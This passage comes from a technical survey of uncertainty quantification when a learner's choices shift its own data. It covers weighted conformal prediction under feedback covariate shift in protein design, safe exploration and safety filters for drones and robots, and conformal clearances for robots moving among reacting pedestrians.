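Ordinary weighted intervals need only one density ratio to calculate how likely each of the n + 1 examples is to be the target one. Under feedback, each example needs its own density ratio, because if a different example had come last, the engineer would have trained her model on different data and might have preferred different proteins. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) similarly notes that, when policies learn from their own data, the usual importance ratios correct for the difference between the old and new policies but do not explicitly account for this dependence.

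### Weighing every possible order

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* gives a weight that works for any joint density f of the n + 1 examples. If we know the examples but not their order, the probability that example i came last is

(sum of f over the orderings with i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Suppose a library contains three variants, numbered 1 to 3. The engineer draws two at random, gets variants 1 and 2, and measures brightnesses of 4 and 6. Her rule is to draw a line through the two measurements. If it slopes upwards, she chooses variant 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 respectively. If it slopes downwards, she reverses these probabilities. Here the line slopes upwards, and she chooses variant 3.

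Its brightness is unknown, so we try candidate values, starting with 5. The three examples have six orderings, two of which put variant 1 last. In both, the engineer would have measured variants 2 and 3 first, with brightnesses of 6 and 5. The line fitted to these two points slopes downwards, so she would have chosen variant 1 with probability 0.6. Each of the two orderings therefore has a density of 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.6, times the label densities. The label densities and the factors of 1/3 are the same in all six orderings, so they cancel. The table repeats this for the other variants and for a candidate brightness of 7.

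| Variant in last place | Chance of choosing it, if variant 3 has brightness 5 | Weight | Chance of choosing it, if variant 3 has brightness 7 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The weights change with the candidate label, which never happens under ordinary covariate shift.

The simpler methods are special cases. If the engineer also chose the third variant at random, all six orderings would have the same density. Each variant comes last in two of the six, so each weight would be 1/3, which matches the 1/(n + 1) of split conformal prediction. If she always used the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, regardless of her measurements, the density ratios would be 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

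Full conformal prediction then uses these weights, without setting any labels aside. For each candidate label, it adds the new example with that label to the data and computes every example's error under a model fitted to the others. It keeps the candidate if the new example's error is no larger than the weighted threshold. The set of kept labels contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

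Two past measurements are far too few for a useful interval, because a candidate is always kept when the new example's own weight exceeds α. The weight can also be too large when the selection rule is not random enough. If the engineer always took variant 3 after an upward line and variant 1 after a downward one, variant 3 would have a weight of 0.5 or 1, so no candidate could be ruled out at 90% coverage.

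### What the exact weights cost

The number of orderings grows factorially. Ten past examples plus a new one have about 40 million orderings, and twenty plus a new one have about 5 × 10¹⁹. The formula also requires the joint density, and people use conformal prediction so they don't need to know it.

Feedback covariate shift makes both problems manageable. The label densities cancel, leaving only the input distribution that produced the first examples and the one that the rule produces from them. For a single round with a rule that ignores the order of the data, the sum shrinks to n + 1 terms, one for each example that could have come last.

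Designers often know both distributions. A laboratory may have created its first variants by random mutation at known rates, and a design program may sample from an explicit formula. If the program improves a sequence step by step, Fannjiang and colleagues suggest running it many times to estimate the distribution of its results. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift to the difficulty of computing such quantities in high-dimensional spaces.

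Full conformal prediction also takes a lot of computing time, because each candidate label changes the data used to fit the models, so n + 1 models are needed per candidate. With 96 measured proteins and a grid of 111 possible brightness values, that is 97 × 111 = 10,767 models for one designed protein. In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, the predictions change linearly with the candidate label, so 97 fits are enough.

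Splitting the data avoids the problem. If some labels train the model and others calibrate it, the calibration labels do not affect which protein is chosen. Given the trained model, the shift is then an ordinary covariate shift, and the ordinary weights are valid. However, the model is worse because it trains on fewer labels, which matters when each label requires laboratory work.

### Designing brighter proteins

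Fannjiang and colleagues tested full conformal prediction on a dataset covering all 8,192 combinations of two parent proteins that differ at thirteen positions. The dataset includes each combination's measured brightness at a red and a blue wavelength, so they could check any protein their rule chose. The rule chose each protein with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted brightness). A protein with a prediction 0.5 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at λ = 2 and 20 times as likely at λ = 6.

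For blue brightness and a 90% target, coverage over 2,000 trials per setting was at most 92.4%, so the intervals were only slightly wider than necessary. But with 96 training proteins and λ of 4 or 6, the intervals often spanned the entire range of brightness in the dataset, which made them useless. At λ = 6 this still happened with 192 training proteins.

Ordinary density-ratio weights, which have no guarantee here, often gave wider intervals than the feedback weights. They would err in the same direction in the three-variant example, giving the new variant a share of 0.6 instead of 0.4 when the candidate brightness is 5. The two kinds of weight became more similar with more training data, a smaller λ or a more heavily penalised model, because replacing one example then changes the design distribution less.

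### Fewer models for one round

Prinster, Saria and Liu (2023), in *JAWS-X*, extend jackknife+ to feedback covariate shift. As in the earlier *JAWS* methods, each labelled example contributes an interval from the model fitted without it. The new weight for example j is proportional to

w(x; D without j) · w(xⱼ; D without j)

where x is the new input and each w is the density ratio that the rule would have produced without example j. The new input's own share, which goes to infinity, is proportional to w(x; D)². If the ratio does not depend on the data, w(x) cancels everywhere and the formula gives the ordinary weights.

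This formula contains no candidate label, so the method needs only n models, however many proteins the engineer designs. For 192 labelled proteins, 200 designs and a grid of 111 labels, full conformal prediction could require 4.3 million models, whereas this method needs 192. The guarantee is again coverage of at least 1 − 2α.

Two versions reduce computation by using only K models. The first keeps the K leave-one-out models with the largest weights. It retains the guarantee but excludes the other examples from the total weight, so the new input's share grows. With equal weights and K = 8, that share is 1/9, or about 11%, which exceeds 10% and makes every 90% interval infinite. The second divides the data into K parts and trains each model with one part left out. This weakens the guarantee by roughly the weight of one part. With 192 examples, equal weights and K = 4, the guaranteed coverage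 falls from 80% to about 56%.

In practice the second version did better than its guarantee. On the protein data, with neural networks and random forests and λ fixed at 2, it kept coverage at or above 90% even with K = 4, and its intervals were about as wide as those of the full method. In a separate comparison with λ up to 3, the full method met the 90% target throughout, while jackknife+ and split conformal prediction without weights lost coverage. Weighted split conformal prediction also met the target, but it trained the model on only half of the labels, so its intervals were generally wider and its designs had lower predicted brightness. These results come from 20 runs with 200 designs each.

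*JAWS-X* also tests active learning on the aircraft-wing data, using estimated weights and eight rounds of 16 labels. Coverage again reached 90%, but the theory only partly explains this, because it assumes exact weights and labelled examples drawn independently from one source. After the first round, the learner had chosen some of those examples itself.

### Several rounds

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* covers the case where the learner chooses data repeatedly, which it calls multistep feedback covariate shift. The joint density contains one selection probability for each round, and the weight multiplies these probabilities within each ordering of the examples, then sums over orderings. An ordering adds little to the sum if even one of its examples would have been an unlikely choice given the examples before it.

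The exact calculation for the fifth choice after 32 random examples has about 52 million terms, even after using the fact that the first 32 were drawn independently. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the selection probabilities of the last d rounds, which reduces the calculation to 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms when d = 2. The coverage guarantee applies to the exact weights, which the shortened ones only approximate, so the evidence that the shortened ones work comes from experiments.

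| Task | Starting labels | Rounds | Rounds kept in the weight (d) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, ridge regression | 32 | 5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Protein design, neural network | 32 for training, 32 for calibration | 10 | 3 or 4 | 500 |
| Active learning, Gaussian process | Varied by dataset | 70 | 3 | 350 |

In all three tasks, average coverage stayed at or above the target in every round. With the one-round weights, by contrast, coverage fell below the target in the second, third and fourth rounds of the first task. Coverage also fell below the target with adaptive conformal inference in the active-learning task, which its long-run guarantee allows.

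Some of the neural network's intervals were infinite. Prinster and colleagues take this as a sign that the selection rule was too aggressive, and they show that limiting its probabilities can keep the intervals finite without losing coverage.

### Error rates from chosen labels

The same dependence also distorts the average error on the labels an active learner has collected. In the two-group population, the learner that requested labels only from group B would measure an error rate of 30% instead of 10%.

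Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to remove this bias. The learner must choose at random, with known probabilities that favour informative examples. Suppose a pool has N examples and the learner labels M of them, choosing the m-th with probability q from those still unlabelled. That example's loss gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1).

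If all the remaining examples are equally likely to be chosen, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An example that was more likely to be chosen gets a smaller weight.

In a pool of four cases, the model gets one wrong, so the true error rate is 25%. The learner labels two cases, and at each draw it is three times as likely to choose the case the model gets wrong as any other case. The table compares the plain average, the usual importance weight of 1/(Nq), and the corrected weight.

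| When the learner draws the wrong case | Probability | Plain average | Usual weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Second | 0.3 | 50% | 20.8% | 27.8% |
| Never | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over draws | | 40% | 18.75% | 25% |

The usual weight gives too low an estimate because the learner never draws the same case twice. Once it has labelled the one case the model gets wrong, the second draw can only be a case the model gets right.

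The correction works only if every unlabelled case has some chance of selection. A learner that never chooses group A would get a corrected error rate of 6% instead of 10%, because it would miss the four points that come from A's errors. Most acquisition rules always pick the highest-scoring case, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that they are easy to randomise, for example by sometimes choosing uniformly from the pool. The corrected estimate also describes the pool, so a shift between pool and target needs a separate correction.

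Training with the weights improved linear regression, but Bayesian neural networks on image data performed about the same or slightly worse. Overfitting makes a flexible network's training error too low, while choosing hard examples makes it too high. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can do harm. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting is no longer a problem. The evaluation must use labels that the model was not trained on, because the weights correct for selection but not for overfitting.

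### When the intervals choose the rule

The feedback guarantee holds for any selection rule, but the rule must be fixed before the data come in. Fannjiang and colleagues' advice conflicts with this requirement. They recommend computing intervals for several values of λ and then choosing one with an acceptable trade-off between predicted quality and uncertainty. In a second experiment, on proteins that form the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, they tried λ from 1 to 7. More than 17% of the prediction sets were infinite at λ = 7, so they suggested 4 or 5.

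An engineer who follows this advice uses a different rule from the one used to compute her weights. The weights for λ = 4 describe how likely each protein would have been to come last if λ were always 4, but with slightly different data she might have chosen 5. The experiments measure coverage for each λ separately, so they do not test coverage when λ is chosen based on the data.

The possible loss is large. If seven 90% intervals missed independently, at least one would miss in 52% of cases. Choosing the design whose interval has the highest lower end would tend to select a miss, because an interval entirely above the true value looks especially good. Intervals from the same data usually miss together, which reduces the problem. The problem was probably minor in the virus experiment, where each trial had 10,000 calibration labels, but it could be serious with only 96 labels.

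The engineer can choose λ in ways that keep the intervals valid. She can divide the permitted error among the seven settings. If each interval has 98.6% coverage, all seven hold together with probability at least 90%, so whichever one she picks also holds with at least that probability. She can also choose λ with one set of labels and compute the final intervals with another. In principle, she could include her method of choosing λ in the rule and calculate the weights for the combined rule. She would then have to repeat the whole comparison for every example that could have come last and every candidate label, and the final intervals would differ from those that guided her choice.

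Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, provide a guarantee for the choice of design algorithm. Their method combines predictions for the designs with held-out labels to forecast what each algorithm would produce. With high probability, every algorithm it selects meets the user's definition of success, and if none qualifies it may select nothing. The guarantee requires known density ratios between the designs and the labelled data, although they also report that the method was effective with estimated ratios in simulated protein and RNA design.

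## Turning an error bound into a safe trajectory

An interval that misses the true value means one disappointing measurement for a protein engineer, but it can mean a broken robot for a robotics team. Suppose a team wants a drone to land faster than a human pilot could. Near the ground, the air under the rotors changes the lift in ways that standard models describe poorly. A model could learn this ground effect from flight data, but the team only has data from slow landings. To get data on fast landings, the team has to fly them, and a fast landing with a wrong model may end in a crash.

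*Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) treats this as covariate shift. The physics is the same at every speed, but a fast landing passes through combinations of height and velocity that slow landings never reach. The source is the flight data collected so far, and the target is the set of states along one proposed trajectory. The team chooses the target, so it can keep the shift small by trying a slightly faster landing each time.

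### Known physics plus a learned remainder

For motion in one dimension, the model is

mass × acceleration = control force + known forces + d

where d is the residual, the force that the standard equations leave out. It can depend on position and velocity. Learning only the residual should take much less data than learning the whole motion.

Liu and colleagues estimate d with the regression form of the robust bias-aware predictor, using features from a deep network. As before, the predictor's standard deviation grows towards that of the base distribution as inputs get further from the data.

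The controller cancels the known forces and the predicted residual, then adds feedback. Let e be the drone's deviation from its reference position, and let s be the rate of change of e plus Λe. The feedback force is −Ks, where K and Λ are gains that the designer chooses. What remains is

M × (rate of change of s) = −Ks + ε

where M is the mass and ε is the model's error, the true residual minus the predicted one. If this error never exceeds εₘ, then s settles to at most εₘ/K. The position deviation settles to at most εₘ/(KΛ) and the velocity deviation to at most 2εₘ/K. Taken together, they lie within a tube around the reference of radius γεₘ, with

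γ = (1/K) · √(1/Λ² + 4).

With M = 1, K = 5 and Λ = 2, the factor γ is 0.2 × √4.25, or about 0.41. The mass cancels in one dimension. Suppose the reference oscillates with amplitude C, and the position must stay below 1.5.

| Largest model error | Tube radius | Largest safe amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

If the task is to reach an amplitude of 1, a model with an error of 0.5 is accurate enough for the team to try that amplitude immediately. If the error is 2, the team has to start with a smaller amplitude and collect more data.

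The second row is more cautious than necessary. The limit applies only to position, but the tube combines position and velocity, and most of its radius comes from velocity. The position deviation alone is at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which would allow an amplitude of 1.3. Liu and colleagues derive this tighter bound as a step in their proof, but their algorithm uses the combined bound.

Higher gains also shrink the tube. Doubling K halves it, but the motors must then be able to supply the larger forces.

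### Bounding the model error

The tube is only as good as εₘ, and Liu and colleagues prove two bounds on the learning error. The first says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error on the target is at most

W × [source variance + slack + complexity + 3D²√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))].

Here W is the largest density ratio. The source variance is an upper limit on the model's average predicted variance on the source data, and the slack is how far the constraints may deviate from the measured averages. The complexity term measures how well the family of functions can fit random noise. D is the largest difference between any two of those functions, and n is the number of examples.

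With D = 1, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.13. If W is 10, this term alone adds 1.3 to the bound, even though no two functions in the family differ by more than 1. The bound is therefore informative only if the proposed trajectory stays close to the data. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent, but successive readings from one flight are not, and neither are examples the learner chooses itself.

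Another mismatch is that the first bound limits the average error, while the tube needs a limit on the maximum. A mean squared error of 0.01 over a landing allows an error of 1 during 1% of it, which could be the last few centimetres.

The second bound does limit the maximum. It is the error on the training data plus (L + L̂) times the distance from that data, where L and L̂ are the steepest slopes of the true residual and the learned model. Designers can limit L̂ when they train the network, but they have to assume a value for L because the physics is unknown. If L + L̂ is 4, moving 0.25 away from the data adds 1 to the possible error.

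The proof of this second bound also has gaps. It replaces the squared error with the difference between the squares of the label and the prediction, which is valid only if the two have the same sign. If the label is 1 and the prediction is −1, the squared error is 4 but the difference of squares is 0. The proof then assumes that the worst example satisfies a condition that training satisfies only on average over the data.

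### The exploration loop

The algorithm starts with the base distribution, no training data and a fixed pool of candidate trajectories. Each round has five steps:

1. Predict the residual's standard deviation at every state along each candidate.
2. Multiply the largest of these by a constant β, and use the result as εₘ.
3. Draw the tube of radius γεₘ around the candidate, and reject the candidate if any part of the tube leaves the safety set.
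4. Run the most ambitious remaining candidate, such as the fastest landing.
5. Add the recorded data and fit the model again.

The most ambitious safe trajectory tends to lie at the edge of what can be certified as safe with the current model. Running it therefore provides data that extend the model where the next attempt will need it, even though the loop has no separate reward for information.

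Liu and colleagues tested it in two simulations. In the first, a pendulum in an unknown wind had to follow a swing of amplitude C, where C was at most 1, while keeping its angle below 1.5. In the second, a drone descended from a height of 1.5 and had to be moving slower than 1 if it touched the ground. The drone's candidate trajectories differed in speed of descent and final height, and some ended in a hover. Those that landed were planned to reach the ground at zero speed, so only a tracking error could cause a hard landing.

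In both tasks, the loop began with cautious trajectories and moved to more aggressive ones without leaving the safety set. On the pendulum, the tracking error fell from round to round. On the drone, Liu and colleagues also ran the same algorithm using Gaussian processes with two different kernels in place of the robust predictor. The drone landed fastest with the robust predictor. They attribute this to the difficulty of choosing a kernel for the ground effect, especially when the model predicts forces in three dimensions at once.

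The paper claims that its method outperforms Gaussian processes on both tasks but shows this only for drone landing time. Narrower tubes let the drone land sooner whether or not they are valid, so landing time should be considered alongside how often the tubes contain the real trajectory. The simulator also used a neural network trained on real flights as the "true" ground effect, which may favour a method that uses a neural network.

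### What the proof assumes and the algorithm skips

The tracking bound limits the eventual deviation, so it may not hold at the start of a run. A drone that starts 0.5 away from its reference is outside a tube of 0.21 until the feedback pulls it back. If the drone starts exactly on the reference, the bound holds from the beginning, so a team can avoid this problem by starting each run there.

The theorem also assumes that the drone stays in the region where εₘ limits the error. But the algorithm evaluates the standard deviation only along the reference, and the real trajectory can lie anywhere in the tube. Suppose the error is at most 0.5 on the reference and rises by 1 for each unit of distance from it. The tube's radius r then has to satisfy r = 0.41 × (0.5 + r), which gives a radius of 0.35 instead of 0.21. If the error rises by more than about 2.4 per unit of distance, no finite tube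 is large enough. A designer could check this by bounding the error over the whole tube and enlarging the tube until its radius matches the one computed from that bound.

The largest gap is in step 2. Liu and colleagues don't compute either of their proven bounds, because the bounds are hard to evaluate. Instead, they use β times the largest predicted standard deviation along the trajectory, with β = 0.5 for the pendulum and β = 1 for the drone. A normally distributed error stays within half a standard deviation 38% of the time and within one standard deviation 68%. Using the largest standard deviation adds a safety margin at most states, but not at the state where that standard deviation occurs.

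Their justification is that, if the true function is a draw from the predicted distribution, the error at one state exceeds c standard deviations with probability at most e^(−c²/2). This limit is 88% for c = 0.5 and 61% for c = 1. By the same inequality, keeping the error within c standard deviations at 100 states at once, with 95% confidence, requires c = 3.9. Treating the true function as a draw from the predicted distribution is also a strong assumption, because the robust predictor is designed for a worst case, not a typical draw.

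The base's standard deviation also puts a ceiling on εₘ. The pendulum's base has a variance of 0.5, so its standard deviation is 0.71, and with a multiplier of 0.5 the ceiling was 0.35. The drone's ceiling was 1. If the real residual can exceed the ceiling, the first and least informed attempts are the least protected. Both simulations stayed safe, but the proven bounds can't be the reason. A team could instead choose the multiplier from errors on held-out flights, which is the idea behind conformal motion planning.

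### Collisions in a successor

*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (Nakka, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combines the same robust regression with a planner that limits the probability of a collision. At a permitted risk of 5%, the planner keeps the predicted position at least √(0.95/0.05) = 4.4 standard deviations from an obstacle. This margin limits the risk to 5% for any distribution with the predicted mean and variance.

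They simulated a spacecraft robot that moves on a flat surface with unknown friction. The planner could aim for low control effort or for informative states, those with a large predicted standard deviation. The table gives the number of collisions in 1,000 runs in which a feedback controller followed the plan without further protection.

| Plan | First round | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the friction | 699 | 563 |
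| Low control effort | 51 | 38 |
| Informative | 227 | 107 |

The learned model prevented most collisions, and more data reduced them further. But after 15 rounds, the informative plans still led to collisions in 10.7% of runs, twice the permitted risk. Nakka and colleagues attribute this to the model's error carrying over into the robot's path, and to the controller, which can require more thrust than the thrusters have where the model is very uncertain. The tracking bound assumes that this thrust is always available.

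They then added a safety filter, a layer that changes commands that would lead to a collision. With the filter, the robot avoided the obstacles in all 20 runs shown. This is encouraging, but a system with a 10% collision rate would also complete 20 runs without a collision 12% of the time.

### Exploring with Gaussian processes

Most earlier work on safe exploration used Gaussian processes. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It tunes a controller's settings without modeling forces or trajectories. It runs the whole system with each setting it tries and records one performance score f, which must never fall below a threshold.

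A Gaussian process predicts each setting's score with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and SafeOpt uses μ − βσ as a lower bound. SafeOpt assumes the score can change no faster than a limit L, called a Lipschitz constant. If a tested setting has a lower bound of 5, the safety threshold is 3 and L is 4, every setting within (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 of it is safe. SafeOpt then tries the most uncertain safe setting that could either be the best or show that more settings are safe. The team has to supply at least one safe setting at the start.

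The multiplier β matters here as much as it does for the drone. The proven formula for it requires an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to the variation the kernel implies. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the formula with a constant, usually 2. They summarise experiments from a longer paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function with a norm of 10.

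| Multiplier β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, correct norm | 0 |
| Proven formula, norm set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula was set to allow failures in at most 100 runs (1%). It stayed well below that limit with the correct norm, but failed in 13% of runs with a norm a quarter of the correct size. Liu and colleagues' multipliers of 0.5 and 1 are smaller than the constant that failed here, although the two models' standard deviations don't mean the same thing.

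### Which assumption can an engineer check?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that no one can currently derive a reliable bound on the norm from engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large bound doesn't help much, both because nobody knows what counts as very large and because the intervals become so wide that the algorithm stops exploring. Estimating the norm by experiment would require trials that are safe before the bound is known.

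Their alternative relies on the Lipschitz constant L and a limit on the measurement noise. If a setting has a measured score of 5, the noise is at most 0.5, L is 4 and the threshold is 3, then every setting within (5 − 0.5 − 3)/4 = 0.375 is safe. The Gaussian process is only used to choose which safe setting to try, so a bad kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. The guarantee is certain rather than probable, provided both limits are right. Engineers often know such limits from physics or detailed simulations.

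In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Their example is a system whose state is multiplied by a constant at every step. The state slowly shrinks toward zero if the constant is 0.9999 but grows without bound if it is 1.0001. A tiny change in the constant thus causes a huge change in the score, exactly at the border of the safe region.

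They estimate the norm from data by generating 1,000 random functions that pass close to the measurements so far and picking a value near the top of the range of their norms. In a test on 200 known functions, the estimate was too low in only two cases. The method also uses separate, often smaller norms near the settings it has already tried, so it can explore faster.

At the failure probabilities used in the experiments, the formal guarantee is a probability of about 89% that all trials are safe. This assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior, so their method assumes a way of generating functions instead of a single number. An engineer can at least plot those functions and judge whether they look plausible.

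In simulation, their algorithm stayed safe on six standard control tasks after the team altered the physics, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. SafeOpt often violated the threshold when it assumed a small norm, and mostly explored too little when it assumed a large one. The team also tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. All 30 trials were safe, and the controller improved significantly.

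The dispute over priors also applies to robust regression. Liu and colleagues present it as a way to avoid needing a good Gaussian-process prior, and it does remove the need to choose a kernel for the residual. But users still have to choose a base distribution, a density estimator and β, and the second learning bound needs a slope for the unknown physics.

### Filters that correct each command

Longer trajectories are harder to certify in advance because the errors add up. A safety filter instead checks safety at each moment. One common type uses a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and must not shrink too quickly. If the function is a drone's distance to a wall in metres, the rule might limit its approach speed to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, and to half that speed when it is half a metre away.

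A model error tightens the rule. If the drone's real speed can differ from the commanded speed by 0.5 metres per second, the filter has to subtract that difference from the limit. At 1 metre, the filter reduces a command of 0.8 metres per second to 0.5, and at half a metre it allows no approach at all.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) applies this worst-case rule to known dynamics plus a learned residual, the same combination as in the drone-landing work. A neural network predicts the residual, and the filter satisfies the barrier condition for every residual within a bound that holds with probability 1 − α. The safety guarantee then holds with the same probability, but only where the bound is valid, which still depends on which states the data cover.

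*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) deals with that question by making certainty a constraint. The filter predicts several steps ahead with an ensemble of networks and searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Every possible outcome has to stay in the safety set and in a "certain set" where the networks largely agree, so the state can't drift to where the model is unreliable without departing from the plan. The sequence must also end in a region where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely.

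The filter measures certainty by dividing the noise variance by the sum of the noise variance and the variance of the networks' predictions. With a noise variance of 1, a prediction variance of 0.25 gives a ratio of 0.8, and a prediction variance of 4 gives 0.2. The designer picks the lowest acceptable ratio. Because the measure is relative to the noise, the networks can disagree more in a noisier region and still pass. The proof assumes that the model has practically no bias inside the certain set, which agreement among the networks can't guarantee.

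Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on simulated benchmarks and report far fewer safety violations than with earlier neural-network filters. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that learns the filter itself. It trains the filter to avoid both failures and states where the model is uncertain, so the filter becomes less restrictive as data arrive. In simulations of a cart with a pole and a walking robot, this approach cut failures by a factor of about 100 compared with established methods.

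### Results on real robots

Hardware tests of learned uncertainty have mostly used small drones. *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (2025) used a Gaussian process to represent the surface of a chair, and a 27-gram Crazyflie drone flew around it without a collision. The uncertainty is in the obstacle's shape, not the drone's dynamics. The drone is too light to carry a depth sensor, so the team built the surface model before the flight.

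*LBA-CBF* (2026) tested a safety filter on the same type of drone under changing dynamics. The filter compares the drone's last three steps of motion with 250,000 candidate disturbance forces and adapts the barrier condition to the forces that fit. The experiments included hovering and flying in wind, and flying with a swinging payload. The filter kept the drone safe with the payload, and the team then cut the rope in flight to change the dynamics abruptly.

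In the wind tests, the candidate forces went up to 0.2 newtons in each horizontal direction, about three-quarters of the drone's weight, so no candidate would have matched a stronger gust. The flights show that the filter adapts quickly. But because they all used the setting that keeps only the best-fitting candidates, they don't test whether guarding against a wider set of forces would make it safer.

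Several other learned filters have run on hardware without an explicit uncertainty estimate. *ORN-CBF* (2025) performed significantly better than planning-based methods on a ground robot, with ten runs per method. Ten runs are too few to measure rare failures, since a filter that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of completing all ten without failing. *FAITH* (2026) put a filter on a humanoid robot, which recovered its balance after a light push while avoiding boxes, but the paper describes these demonstrations as qualitative and gives no failure rates. In tests reported in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the barrier value briefly became negative, which a valid barrier condition should have prevented. The robot still avoided a collision because the designers had left a physical margin around the obstacles.

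## When a new controller changes the data it was tested on

In the drone-landing simulations, the team chose the safety multiplier by hand. A team that can record some runs can more directly measure how far off the model's predictions were and keep that much extra distance. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, called conformal motion planning, and explains why it can fail around people who react to the robot.

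### A clearance measured from past errors

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a square full of pedestrians, and a model predicts where each of them will walk. Conformal motion planning has four steps:

1. Record a number of crossings, with everyone's predicted and actual paths.
2. Score each crossing by the largest distance between any person's predicted and actual position at any moment.
3. Take the conformal quantile of these scores. With 99 crossings and a 90% target, it is the 90th smallest.
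4. Plan a path that keeps the required distance plus this quantile from every predicted position.

If the required distance is 0.8 metres and the quantile is 0.5 metres, the planner stays 1.3 metres from each predicted position. A person who strays at most 0.5 metres from the prediction is then at least 0.8 metres from the robot. Because each crossing has a single score, the 90% applies to the whole crossing, not just to each moment.

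The guarantee requires the next crossing to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, but the robot left people less room in those recordings. Now that it takes a wider path, some people who used to step aside walk straight on, and others who were never near it have to dodge. People react as they did before, but to different robot movements, so this is a policy-induced shift. The team could record new crossings, but the errors on those would give a new clearance, which would change the robot's path again. Density-ratio weights help little if the new path never occurs in the old recordings.

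The old clearance can be too large or too small. Binny and Dixit (2025) found both problems in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, where they calibrated clearances once and then let simulated vehicles use them in traffic. In a test with two vehicles, only one of which used a clearance, 0.3% of positions fell outside the predicted regions, far below the 15% allowed. The vehicle using the clearance was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. When three vehicles all used clearances, 40% of positions fell outside, well above the 10% allowed.

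### Looking for a clearance that reproduces itself

Binny and Dixit repeat the cycle. The team runs the robot with the current clearance, records the errors and computes a new quantile, stopping when the clearance barely changes. The goal is a fixed point, where running the robot with a given clearance produces errors whose quantile equals that clearance.

Suppose a clearance of q metres produces errors with a quantile of 1.2 − 0.5q, because people walk more predictably when they have more room. Starting from zero, the search gives 1.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75, approaching the fixed point at 0.8. If people react more strongly and the quantile is 2 − 1.5q, the fixed point is still 0.8, but a search that starts at 0.7 goes to 0.95, 0.58 and 1.14, moving further from the fixed point each time. There may be no fixed point at all. If the quantile is 1 metre for clearances below 0.8 metres and 0.5 metres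 otherwise, the search alternates between 1 and 0.5 forever.

To steady the search, Binny and Dixit move only part of the way to each new quantile:

new clearance = (1 − γ) · old clearance + γ · new quantile.

In the second example, γ = 0.5 cuts the distance to the fixed point to a quarter each round, while γ = 0.9 still increases it by a quarter. No value of γ creates a fixed point in the third example.

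Their theorem shows that a unique fixed point exists and the search finds it if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the distribution of everyone's paths changes per metre of clearance. The second is how much the quantile changes per unit of change in that distribution. They measure changes in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the paths would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

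Either sensitivity can be large. As the clearance grows, a gap between two pedestrians eventually becomes too narrow, and the planner switches abruptly to a detour. Binny and Dixit acknowledge that their condition rules out such switches. They also argue that the second sensitivity is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this is doubtful. Suppose the error is 0.1 metres in 89% of crossings and 1 metre in the other 11%, so the 90% quantile is 1 metre. If the error in 2% of crossings drops from 1 metre to 0.1 metres, the average path moves by only 0.018 metres, but the quantile falls by 0.9 metres, 50 times as much.

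In the simulations, vehicles started on a circle and crossed towards the far side. The table compares no clearance, one calibration, the repeated search, and a search that also retrains the path predictor in every round. Success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Vehicles | Method | Collisions | Success | Positions outside region | Detour of main vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
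| 2 | No clearance | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 0.12 |
| 2 | One calibration | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| 2 | Repeated search | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% | 0.32 |
| 2 | Search with retraining | 1.5% | 97.0% | 4.1% | 0.29 |
| 3 | No clearance | 35.2% | 24.5% | – | 0.17 |
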